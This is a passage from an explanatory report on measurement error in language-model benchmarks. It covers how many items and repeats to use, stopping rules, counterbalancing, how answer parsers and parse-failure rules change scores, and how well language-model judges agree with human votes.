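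In the 200-problem test, 130 problems have a success probability of 1, 30 have 0 and 40 have 0.5. B is therefore 0.1375 and W is 0.05. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points.

| Attempts at each item | Total answers | Error for similar problems in general | Error for these 200 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.06 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 400 | 2.85 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.72 | 0.71 |
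| 10 | 2,000 | 2.67 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.62 | 0 |

For a claim about arithmetic problems in general, most of the possible gain comes from the first few repeats, and even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14%. Asking 400 different problems once each would require the same number of answers as asking 200 problems twice, and would cut the error to 2.17 points.

Zhou and colleagues gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats could have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The study used a temperature of 0.3, and repeats should help more at higher temperatures or on tests with more problems of medium difficulty.

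A common mistake is to treat every answer as an independent item. Five attempts at 200 problems give 1,000 answers, and the usual formula for independent answers gives a standard error of 1.37 points. This is about half the correct standard error for similar problems in general and about twice the correct one for these 200 (see table). Zhou and colleagues found errors of about the same size in their data. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were too close to separate.

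New items can be expensive to write and check, so repeating existing items may still be a better use of money. If a new item costs c_p and one more answer costs c_g, the number of answers per item that gives the most precision for a fixed budget is √[(W × c_p) / (B × c_g)]. In the arithmetic example, this is about six if a new item costs 100 times as much as an answer, and about two if it costs ten times as much. Estimating W requires at least two answers to the same item, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three.

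An evaluator can also use the extra answers for different prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), items accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU. A plan that used two-thirds of its answers for repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that added more items first and then more prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the same point with artificial data on language models rating short written requests by learners of English. Repeating one prompt five times raised a reliability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, but using four prompts once each raised it to 0.84.

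### Repeats in a comparison of two models

Repeats help much more when two models answer the same items. A hard item is usually hard for both models, so much of the variation between items cancels out when their scores are compared.

Suppose a second model performs identically on 160 of the arithmetic problems but has a 60% chance of solving each of the 40 uncertain ones, compared with 50% for the first model. Its true lead is two points. If the evaluator runs each model once per problem and compares them item by item, the standard error of the lead is 2.2 points, so the test cannot reliably detect it. With ten attempts per problem, the standard error falls to about 0.75 points and the lead is clear.

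Miller (2024) recommended averaging repeated answers in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and Wang later measured how much this helps across more than 100,000 pairs of models. Variation between attempts at the same item was typically larger than the variation between items that remained after pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% would need to differ by 11 points for a significant result if the evaluator asks each question once and ignores the pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

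This is compatible with the finding that repeats barely narrow the interval around one model's score. An evaluator measuring how well a model does arithmetic should add more problems, but repeats may help more in determining which of two similar models is better. Outsiders can make the paired comparison themselves only if the evaluator publishes the result of every attempt at every item.

### The statistical model in NIST AI 800-3

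In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate way to separate the two sources of error. Their generalised linear mixed model estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty, and treats the questions as a sample from a wider population. They applied it to 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of knowledge).

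For accuracy on similar questions in general, the statistical model gave nearly the same scores as simple averaging but narrower intervals, so an evaluator can get more precise estimates from the same answers. For accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, NIST warns that the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions) makes the interval too wide.

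The model can also show why two tasks with the same score need different numbers of repeats. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. When they answered questions about small tables, their results were fairly consistent on each question but differed more from question to question. When they judged whether arguments were logically valid, their results on the same question varied more, so repeats would improve the precision of the logic score more.

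Estimates of question difficulty are a useful by-product. On GPQA Diamond, they were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. People and language models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong.

This extra information depends on assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine, and evaluators can check only some of them. Simple averaging with a correct interval is easier for an outsider to recompute. An evaluator who uses the mixed model should publish its exact specification and the item-level results, so that others can refit it or try a different one.

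### Deciding on the number of repeats in advance

An evaluator who looks at the score to decide when to stop can bias it, even if they publish every run. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 75%, and the evaluator averages all the runs so far after each one, stopping as soon as the average exceeds 75%. Ignoring exact ties, the chance of stopping within five runs is also about 75%. If the number of runs were fixed in advance, the average would have only a 50% chance of exceeding the true accuracy. An outsider could not detect the problem from the files, because every output would be genuine.

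The number of attempts can vary between items if the evaluator sets the stopping rule beforehand. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when an estimate is precise enough, whether the score is high or low. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned attempts each, it would have avoided 57% to 97% of the attempts. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

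However, precision depends partly on the score. For right-or-wrong answers, the interval is narrowest near 0% and 100%, so a lucky streak can end the attempts at an item early. The program partly guards against stopping too soon after a run of failures by continuing for longer when a model almost never succeeds, since a safety evaluator may be looking for a rare success. Ordinary confidence intervals assume a fixed number of attempts. *CITE* (2026) offers a method that remains valid when the evaluator stops early, though it needs somewhat more evidence to reach a conclusion.

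A dated plan lets outsiders check that the rule came before the results. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its whole specification before collecting any data and gave the file a digital fingerprint. Any change requires a new version, and results published under that version must mention the change. Like the fingerprints in *Measurement Boundaries*, this one is convincing only if somebody else holds a dated copy.

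*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tests a stricter approach. Researchers register their prompt and settings, then repeat the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they cannot have tuned their choices on that model.

### What to randomise

Repeats can be numerous, independent and planned in advance, yet still share a bias from the way the evaluator arranged the test.

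| What to randomise | What a fixed arrangement can do | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Order of answer options | Reward a model that favours one position | The order shown for each item |
| Order of items | Leave only easy items in a run that stops early | The position and time of each request |
| Worked examples | Suit one model by luck, or hint that the answer is usually B | The examples sent with each item |
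| Subset of items | Take all the items from one subject | The identifier of every chosen item |
| Judge for each answer | Give one model's answers to a more lenient judge | The judge that graded each answer |

Item order matters if a run ends early, even when a model answers each question separately. In their *JudgeSense* study, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran out of credit after 44 of 260 requests to one model and 170 of 260 to another. They withheld the affected results because too few items remained. If an evaluator has sorted the items by difficulty, a score from a partial run will be biased as well as imprecise. Pilditch requires random order for early stopping, but Inspect, the evaluation framework that the program works with, does not shuffle items by default.

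When comparing models, the evaluator should normally draw one subset of items and give it to every model, since separate draws would lose the benefit of pairing. Every model should normally get the same worked examples too, although drawing new ones for each item prevents a single lucky set from affecting the whole score. Having every judge grade every answer is safest. If that costs too much, the evaluator can divide each model's answers among the judges at random, so that only chance can give a model more than its share of lenient grading.

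### Random assignment and counterbalancing

Counterbalancing puts the right answer in each position equally often, whereas random assignment does so only on average. Suppose a test has 200 questions with two options each. If the evaluator tosses a coin to order the options for each question, the right answer will be option A about 100 times, but the count could easily be anywhere from 86 to 114. A model that always answers A could therefore score anywhere from 43% to 57%. If the evaluator asks every question in both orders, that model will score exactly 50%.

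Bellibatlu and colleagues adopted the second method after a serious mistake. *JudgeSense* tests whether judges give the same verdict when their instructions are reworded, and some of its tasks ask them to choose between two texts. An earlier version, since withdrawn, always put the correct text first. A judge that always answered A looked perfect, and most judges appeared completely consistent. The new version presents every pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers A scores 50%.

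Asking each question in both orders doubles the number of model calls but not the number of items, so the analysis must still treat the two orders as one item. With four options there are 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put each option in each position once. Evaluators can use fewer calls by asking each question once, placing the correct answer in each position equally often, and choosing at random which questions get which position.

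Counterbalancing removes only the imbalances the evaluator has thought of. Random assignment also protects against unknown ones, but only on average, so a short test can still have a noticeable imbalance. Evaluators can balance the factors they know about and randomise the rest.

### How a fixed rotation gave away the answers

While rebuilding *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu and colleagues made another mistake that was harder to see. They had five templates for the judge's instructions, which made ten possible pairs, and a program assigned one pair to each item in a fixed rotation. But the items alternated between correct and incorrect answers. Because ten is even, each pair was used only with correct answers or only with incorrect ones.

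The table reconstructs the problem by taking the pairs in numerical order.

| Item | Answer | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Incorrect | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | Correct | 1 and 4 |
| 4 | Incorrect | 1 and 5 |
| 5 | Correct | 2 and 3 |
| 6 | Incorrect | 2 and 4 |
| 7 | Correct | 2 and 5 |
| 8 | Incorrect | 3 and 4 |
| 9 | Correct | 3 and 5 |
| 10 | Incorrect | 4 and 5 |

Item 11 is correct again and gets templates 1 and 2, so the pattern continues and anyone can tell from the pair of templates whether an item is correct. Template 2 appears with three correct answers and one incorrect, and template 4 with one correct and three incorrect. This matches the 75/25 split that Bellibatlu and colleagues report for two templates. A judge that said "yes" to everything would be right 75% of the time with template 2 and 25% of the time with template 4. An evaluator might conclude that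 the wording had a large effect on the judge, even though the judge ignored it.

The usual checks would not reveal this, because half the answers are correct and the program uses every pair equally often. Repeating the test would only measure the false effect more precisely. Bellibatlu and colleagues found their faults by checking what a rule that requires no understanding could score, and by looking for anything in the files that predicted the answer.

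Random assignment would have broken the link. With 250 items, each template would appear about 100 times, usually with 40 to 60 correct answers. Assigning the pairs separately within the correct and incorrect items would make the split almost exactly even. Before the first run, an evaluator can take a few minutes to count how often each arrangement goes with each right answer. That check would have exposed this fault.

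The repaired design still gives each item only one pair of templates, so different templates go with different items. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim that any template is more stable than another. Comparing templates directly would require testing every item with every template.

### What a published seed secures

To recreate a shuffled order of options or a random subset of items, an outsider needs the seed, the original code, the same version of the software and the items in their original order. Publishing the shuffled order or the subset itself is safer, because anyone can then use it without rerunning the shuffle.

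A seed sent to a model is much less dependable. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) found that repeating identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company gave different outputs in all four comparisons. On a system that the researchers controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched exactly. The hosted sample is tiny, and the service may have silently ignored the seed. An outsider who gets a different output from a hosted model therefore cannot conclude that the evaluator reported the wrong seed.

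Publishing a seed does not prove that the evaluator tried only one. Suppose a model has answered 150 of 200 problems correctly, and the evaluator reports its score on a random subset of 50. Scores on different subsets will average 75%, with a standard deviation of about 5.3 points. The best of ten seeds will typically give about 83%, and anyone who uses the published seed will get the same subset. To rule out choosing among seeds, the evaluator can register the seed before the first run or take it from a public number nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of a later lottery draw.

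## How scoring programs read answers, and what they do when they find none

After the last run, a scoring program gives each reply a verdict. Its parser looks for the answer in the text, and if it finds none, a parse-failure rule determines the verdict. In the train example, the parser took the last number in the reply and read 35 instead of 155. The parse-failure rule did not apply because the parser had found a number. It would have applied to a reply that hit the token limit before giving any number.

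### Six rules for a reply with no readable answer

*Same Outputs, Different Scores* takes an example from MMAD, a benchmark in which models inspect pictures of industrial parts. The question was whether a part was defective, with the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", and the reference answer was "Yes". The model wrote "The object is a nail." A person would record that the model never answered, but a scoring program has to give or withhold the mark, and the rules in use give different results.

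| Rule | What the program does | Verdict on "The object is a nail." |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | Gives no mark | Wrong |
| Closest option | Picks the option whose text most resembles the reply | Correct |
| Random option | Picks any option by chance | Correct half the time |
| Default answer | Assigns a fixed answer, such as "yes" | Correct if the default is "yes" |
| Second model | Asks a language model which option the reply chose | None yet: a careful reader finds no choice, so the program needs another rule |
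| Option probabilities | Ignores the reply and compares the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" | Either |

MMAD uses the closest-option rule, so the reply earns a mark. Its program calls a standard text-comparison function, which doubles the number of characters that two texts share in the same order and divides by their combined length. "Yes" shares an "e" and an "s" with the 21-character reply, which gives 4/24, or 0.17. "No" shares only an "o", because the function is case-sensitive, which gives 2/23, or 0.09. The function can reject weak matches, but MMAD sets the minimum similarity to zero, so the program always selects an option.

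The random rule at least has a predictable effect. If 20% of replies are unreadable and each question has four options, it adds about five percentage points to the score. A default answer may add much more or nothing, depending on how often the default is right.

A second model that looks for the answer avoids many of these accidents, because it can recognise an answer expressed in words. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, gave five reasoning models their own replies with the cue "Answer:" added and scored the short output. On MMLU, this raised each model's score by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best of five pattern-matching parsers. When the two methods disagreed, human readers agreed with the restated answer far more often.

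However, a second model may solve some of the questions itself instead of only reading the answers. This probably happened with one of the five, R1-Llama-8B, which scored 68.8% when it restated its own answers and 72.5% when the stronger Qwen3-8B restated them. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) also found that language models make systematic errors when they extract answers, and that pattern matching often underestimates the model under test.

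Comparing option probabilities needs no parser, but the program must read them at the right position in the reply. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, put the same 1,000 MMLU questions to one Qwen model in several ways. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers out and 75.8% when the program compared option probabilities after a plain prompt. With a chat-formatted prompt, the probability comparison gave only 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The program had read the probabilities at the first position of the reply, where this model did not reliably put its letter. The same mismatch lowered a Llama model's score by 12.6 points and a Mistral model's by only 1.6.

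Some models also favour one letter regardless of the question. On the medical benchmark OmniMedVQA, Llama-3.2-11B gave "A" the highest probability on 459 of 600 questions, although "A" was correct on 29%. It scored 40.3% by option probabilities and 56.5% by the closest-option rule. Scoring by option probabilities also prevents a model from reasoning before it answers.

### The same outputs under different rules

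*Same Outputs, Different Scores* measured the effect of these rules using the released scoring code of eight benchmarks that combine pictures and text. Five open models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, answered the questions at temperature zero. The study stored every reply and then changed only the parse-failure rule, so any difference in the scores came from that rule.

On MMAD, which has 1,670 items, the results were as follows.

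| Model | Replies with no readable letter | Score if these count as wrong | Score with the closest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 44.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 52.2% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | Same under both rules | Same under both rules |

The rule therefore raised Pixtral's score by 21 points and Llama's by 22, but didn't change the scores of the three models that gave clean letter answers. An evaluator who tested only those three would not see that the rule can affect scores.

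Oddly, Pixtral scored higher on items where it gave no letter than on items where it did. It gave no letter on 489 items, and the closest-option rule marked about 354 of them (72%) correct. When it did give a letter, it was right 63% of the time.

Neither the prompt nor the token limit explains the missing letters. MMAD prompts the model to answer with an option's letter, but Pixtral once replied, "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly," without giving one. Gaps of 18 and 17 points remained after the limit was raised from 16 to 64 tokens.

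The effect was usually smaller on the other benchmarks. The table shows how many points the released rule added, compared with counting unreadable replies as wrong.

| Benchmark | Released parse-failure rule | Largest gain for any of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| MMAD | Closest option | 22.0 |
| PMC-VQA | Closest option | 9.7 |
| OmniMedVQA | Closest option | 8.3 |
| MMMU | Random option | 8.7 |
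| ScienceQA | Random option | 30.3 |
| POPE | "Yes" | 2.5 |
| MathVista | Second model, then closest option | 1.7 |
| MathVision | Count as wrong | 0 |

MathVista's closest-option rule seemed to add ten points when applied directly to the raw replies, but it added only 0.9 points on average when a second model extracted the answers first. None of the papers that introduced these benchmarks reports how much the rule contributes to its scores.

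To check what the models had answered, the study also had two people read, between them, 130 replies from Pixtral and Llama on MMAD, 110 of which had no readable letter. Without seeing the reference answer or any program's verdict, they recorded which option the model had chosen, or that it had chosen none or several. Both people read 40 of the replies and agreed on 38 (a kappa of 0.91). Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human label on 127 of the 130.

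The models chose an option in only 23% of the 110 replies without a letter, yet the closest-option rule marked 72% of all 110 correct. Most of the extra marks on MMAD therefore went to replies in which the model had not chosen an option.

The same kind of rule can also lower scores. PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark with about four options per question, applies its closest-option matching to every reply, including those that clearly give a letter. This replaced the correct option with a wrong one on 153 of 600 items for Llama and lowered Llama's score by 19 points overall.

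The study found no reliable change in the ranking of models when only the parse-failure rule was varied. But a stable ranking is little help to factory staff who want to know whether Pixtral finds 44% or 66% of the right answers.

### Where the parser looks

A parser can find a letter in every reply and still pick the wrong one. MMAD comes with 13 scoring programs for different models. Eleven keep the last matching letter in the reply, and two keep the first. The choice makes no difference for a model that writes only a letter, but Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reasons before it answers and often begins by repeating the list of options. It scored 78.4% when the program kept the last letter and 68.9% when it kept the first. All of its replies contained a readable letter, so the parse-failure rule never applied.

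Taking the last letter recovered the model's stated answer every time in that test. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) describes the same danger in a study where models see several candidate answers before giving their own. If a model mentions a candidate's answer of 50, checks it and settles on 42, a program that keeps the first answer records 50. The researchers registered a comparison of both parsers before generating the new replies.

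As the train example shows, the last match is not always best. A small difference in the pattern can matter more than where the match appears. ScienceQA's parser accepts "The answer is B." but rejects "The answer is (B)." Llama-3.2-11B used the parentheses in 460 of its 507 unreadable replies. The program discarded these answers and picked options at random. Accepting both forms, and counting the remaining failures as wrong, raised Llama's score from 44.8% to 74.3% and moved it from last place to fourth.

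Text-only benchmarks have the same problem. Verma used three parsers to score the same replies to GSM8K's 1,319 school mathematics problems. The parser that took the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.4%, and the one that took the number after a special marker gave 87.9%. A looser parser, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" and for equals signs, gave 54.6% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

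These differences can also change which model appears better. Jo and colleagues found that the ranking of their five reasoning models on MMLU changed with the parser. Some parsers made Qwen3-8B look better than Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the same family. Restating the answers ranked the family by size. That ranking is plausible because larger models are expected to do better, but that expectation alone cannot show that a parser is right.

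### Changes that nobody reported

Because a few lines of code can change a score this much, editing them creates a new version of the test. Developers do not always announce these changes. MMMU's parser searches the whole reply, while the parser of its successor, MMMU-Pro, searches only the text after the last "Answer:". According to *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, neither paper mentions the change. The difference between MMAD's 13 programs is also visible only in the code.

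Researchers may change more than the parser. The older method of running ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, did not let the model compare the answer choices directly. Borchmann (2025) reports that some researchers had "quietly shifted" to a method that does, and attributes most of the test's apparent difficulty, compared with its easier companion set, to the older method. A reader who compares an old score with a new one may therefore mistake a change in method for progress by the models.

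*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, handled such a change well. Its developers inspected apparent reasoning failures by hand and found that exact matching was causing some of them. They gave the affected items a fixed list of options and reran every model on those items. Every model's score rose in one of the two test conditions, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. The developers gave the revised benchmark a new version number and stated that its scores are not comparable with the old ones. They also reported that the fixed options had made some answers easier to guess.

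### Is counting unreadable answers as wrong neutral?

Counting an unreadable answer as wrong prevents a model from earning a mark for an answer it never gave. On MathVision, between 54% and 69% of each model's replies were unreadable, yet the rule added nothing to any score. The rule also keeps every item in the calculation. Lyu (2026) chose it for that reason in *Same Answer, New Box*, since a parser that could skip items might raise a model's accuracy by skipping the hard ones.

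The human check on MMAD also supports counting replies without a letter as wrong. In 17% of the 110 such replies, or about 19, the model had stated the right answer in words, for example by writing "No", so marking them wrong was a mistake. But the closest-option rule made about 69 mistakes on the full sample of 130, giving 65 marks that the models had not earned and withholding four that they had. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* reasonably concludes that no rule is a safe default, but on this test counting replies without a letter as wrong led to far fewer mistakes.

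Even so, the rule treats two models equally only if the parser misses the same share of their correct answers. Suppose two models each solve 160 of the 200 arithmetic problems. The first always writes its answers in digits, but the second writes a tenth of its correct answers in words, such as "a hundred and fifty-five minutes". A parser that reads only digits would score the first model at 80% and the second at 72%, even though both solved the same number of problems.

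Lyu found a large bias of this kind in comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that here rewards answers a program can check. Much of the apparent improvement was a change in where the model wrote its answer. The training often teaches a model to put its final answer in a box, the mathematical notation that many parsers look for. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain after training was 30.6 points with a parser that read only boxes. On the same replies, it was 9.8 points with a parser that also read answers stated in the text, and 1.0 with a third parser copied from another public program.

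Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain on three multiple-choice benchmarks to answer format, across four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters each. The figure was 77% when language models read the full replies. Lyu wrote the prompts and chose which parsers to apply to these benchmarks, so the 82% does not estimate how much of developers' published gains comes from format. For a pair with 32 billion parameters, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain, because the untrained model already put its answers in the box when asked.

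In both ScienceQA and Lyu's comparison, the main problem was that the parser could not read clear answers. Better parsing would remove most of the bias without giving marks for guesses. So an evaluator can reasonably keep counting unreadable answers as wrong, as long as the parser accepts the ways the tested models answer.

Another option is to leave out unreadable replies, which affects scores more when there are many of them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excluded them. Its two-stage reader, a language model backed up by pattern matching, failed on only 71 of 102,048 replies from commercial systems, so including them would have given almost the same overall score. On MMAD, leaving them out would have raised Pixtral's score from 44% to 63%.

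### How often models fail the format

The rate of unreadable answers varies widely between models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 open models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. For six of these models, the table gives the percentage of replies in which the parser found no answer.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
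|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 83.0 | 6.3 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1.6 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 |

Larger models generally had fewer parse failures, but Llama-3 70B was an exception on MATH, a set of competition problems. The scoring program gave it a score 73 points lower than a language model judge did, almost entirely because of parse failures. Llama-3 8B had the same token limit and failed far less often, so the cause is probably the way the larger model presented its answers.

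A score can be unfair even when few replies are unreadable. Qwen-3 32B had almost no unreadable replies on MMLU but still lost 28 points. The parser took everything after "Final answer:" and the program then required an exact match with the letter, so a reply ending in "Final answer: B) 5 m/s" would be marked wrong even if B was correct. Across the multiple-choice tests, Qwen-3 32B dropped about 18 places among the 36 models, mostly because of such mismatches.

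Another language model judged which answers were correct in this study, and it agreed with human readers on 97.5% of 3,212 replies. The disagreements are too few to explain losses of this size.

### Should a format failure count against a model?

A business whose software looks for a line beginning "Final answer:" needs to know how often a model omits it. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts such failures as wrong, partly because they reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important skill, but argue that formatting failures should not distort scores meant to measure knowledge or mathematical ability.

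An evaluation could report separately how often the model followed the format and how often its answer was right, whatever the format. A single score of 60% could describe a model that always follows the format and knows 60% of the answers, or one that knows every answer but formats only 60% of them correctly, a problem that a better prompt alone might fix.

The failure rate can mislead even as a measure of following instructions if the test itself causes failures. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* had to improve its Korean parser and rescore every reply, so some of the earlier failures were not caused by the models. Lyu applied a parser that looks for a line beginning "Answer:" to replies whose prompts had never asked for one. The parser gave the trained models exactly 0% in most of the comparisons it scored.

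A reply cut off by the token limit can also look like a format failure. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens, and 59% of the replies reached the limit. The score was 52%, compared with 93% at 1,024 tokens. A format failure is therefore evidence about the model only if the prompt asked for the format, the parser accepts reasonable versions of it and the model had enough tokens to finish.

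Stricter instructions only partly solve the problem. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to write only the final-answer line, the replies became easier to read, but average accuracy on GSM8K was 43.1%, compared with 73.6% when the models could reason first.

### What the evaluator should publish

To check a score, an outsider needs the exact version of the scoring code that produced it. "We extracted the final answer" would describe all three of Verma's GSM8K parsers, yet their scores differed by 36 points. Verma asks evaluators to state how the program treats several candidate answers, missing answers, and variations in numbers such as commas, signs, decimals and units. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning, does some of this. It prints its search patterns in the order the program tries them and names its two parsing methods so that readers can compare them.

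The evaluator should also publish the percentage of unreadable answers for each model. An average over all models would hide the problem on MMAD, where three models had no unreadable answers and two had about a third of their answers unreadable. Alongside this percentage, the evaluator should state where the parser looks for an answer and which match it keeps, since Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had no unreadable answers and its score still rose or fell by 9.5 points.

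Reporting scores under at least two rules shows how much the choice of rule matters. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* recommends scoring once with unreadable answers counted as wrong and again with the closest-option rule. For Pixtral on MMAD, the evaluator would report 44.4% and 65.6%, with 29% of replies unreadable. The gap is a useful warning, but the higher score includes many marks for replies like the one about the nail. Lyu suggests rescoring the replies with a second parser that accepts answers in the text, which is more informative because it shows how many real answers the first parser missed. This takes little extra work, since it requires no new replies from the models.

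If the two scores differ noticeably, somebody should read a sample of the answers. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* estimates that its human check takes about one working day per benchmark. The developers of the multilingual model *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) had a person mark 1,200 replies from three other models, then compared those marks with the ones from pattern matching and from a language model. They used the comparison to justify scoring with a language model.

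All of these checks require the raw replies, and the files can be large. Lyu's study produced 264 files, and only eight fitted within the size limit of the site that hosts the paper. Lyu offers the rest on request and has published a digital fingerprint of each one, which would reveal any later change.

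## Which model is the judge

A parser cannot mark summaries or advice, because a good answer could take many forms. Human marking is slow and expensive. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model judges as a cheaper substitute that developers can run whenever they want.

Evaluators use judges in three ways. A judge with a reference answer decides whether a reply matches it, so it could accept "two hours and thirty-five minutes" for the train problem even though the stored answer is 155. A judge with a rubric scores a reply against written criteria, such as the soundness of a research proposal. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two replies to the same request, and the evaluator turns the verdicts into win rates or a ranking. The judge's preferences can usually affect the verdict least when it has a reference answer and most in a pairwise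 comparison without one.

### What identifies a judge

An evaluator should publish the same details for the judge as for the tested model: the snapshot, provider, temperature, reasoning effort and token limit. Naming the benchmark is not enough, because the same benchmark can be run with different judges. Lushtaku and colleagues list the original judges of several benchmarks. Arena-Hard v2.0, a set of 750 requests, uses GPT-4.1 by default, but its official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5. The two releases of m-Arena-Hard, a multilingual version, used different snapshots of GPT-4o.

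If several judges form a panel, readers also need to know its members and voting rule. Suppose five judges compare two replies and vote A, A, B, tie and tie. A wins by two votes to one if ties count as abstentions, but neither reply wins if a win requires three of the five votes. The rule should also cover cases where a member refuses to judge.

### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured how much a ranking depends on the judge. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user sends a request to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply. The comparisons covered nine models in 33 pairings. Five judges from three companies received the same prompt and judged each comparison twice, once with the replies in each order. If a judge picked a different model each time, Han and Kim recorded a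 tie.

They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis code before collecting the main results. They predicted that the median judge's ranking would have a tau above 0.8 with the ranking from human votes, but it was 0.67. For the 23 pairings in which the human votes produced a statistically significant winner, the last column of the table shows how many significant winners each judge found and how many of those matched the human one.

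| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs of models in the opposite order (of 36) | Winners that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
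| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

Evaluators who have no human votes often check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheaper judges, Flash-Lite, Haiku and Luna. On average, 80% of the winners a single judge picked matched the human votes, compared with 90% of the winners two judges agreed on.

All of that gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite picked the same 22 correct winners and the same wrong one, so checking one against the other added nothing. An evaluator who started with Luna and kept only the winners that Haiku confirmed would go from 7 right out of 14 to 7 right out of 8. One who started with Haiku and kept only the winners that Luna confirmed would go from 22 right out of 23 to 7 right out of 8, and would have no result for the other 15 pairings. Without human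 votes, neither evaluator could tell which judge was unreliable.

Collecting more verdicts did not fix a judge that was badly aligned with human preferences. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably picked the same winner as humans in 22 of the 23 pairings with a clear human preference, and needed only 25 verdicts per pairing. Luna failed to do so in 16 of the 23, even with up to 100 verdicts per pairing. Han and Kim suggest collecting a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task.

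### One human vote as the reference

Each comparison in the study has one user's vote, and the user may not have preferred the more correct reply. Such votes are noisy. When Lushtaku and colleagues relabelled 200 arena requests themselves, their kappa was only 0.2, about the same as the median judge's in Han and Kim's study. A low kappa on this kind of data is therefore weak evidence about a judge. The rankings are better evidence because the noise in single votes partly averages out.

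The same problem affects Han and Kim's finding that judges tend to disagree with the human voter on the same comparisons. When all three cheaper judges picked a winner, all three went against the vote 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. A bias shared by the judges could explain the difference, but so could the voters' choices. If one user in eight chose the reply that most people would reject, three perfect judges would all disagree with the vote in 12.5% of comparisons.

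The larger Anthropic judges agreed with voters less than Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than to presentation, but they did not test this. They also ran Luna with reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor result. Leaving Luna out raises the median tau to 0.78, just below the predicted 0.8. A planned sixth judge might also have changed the median, but Han and Kim dropped it for practical reasons after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges.

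### Equal accuracy, different leniency

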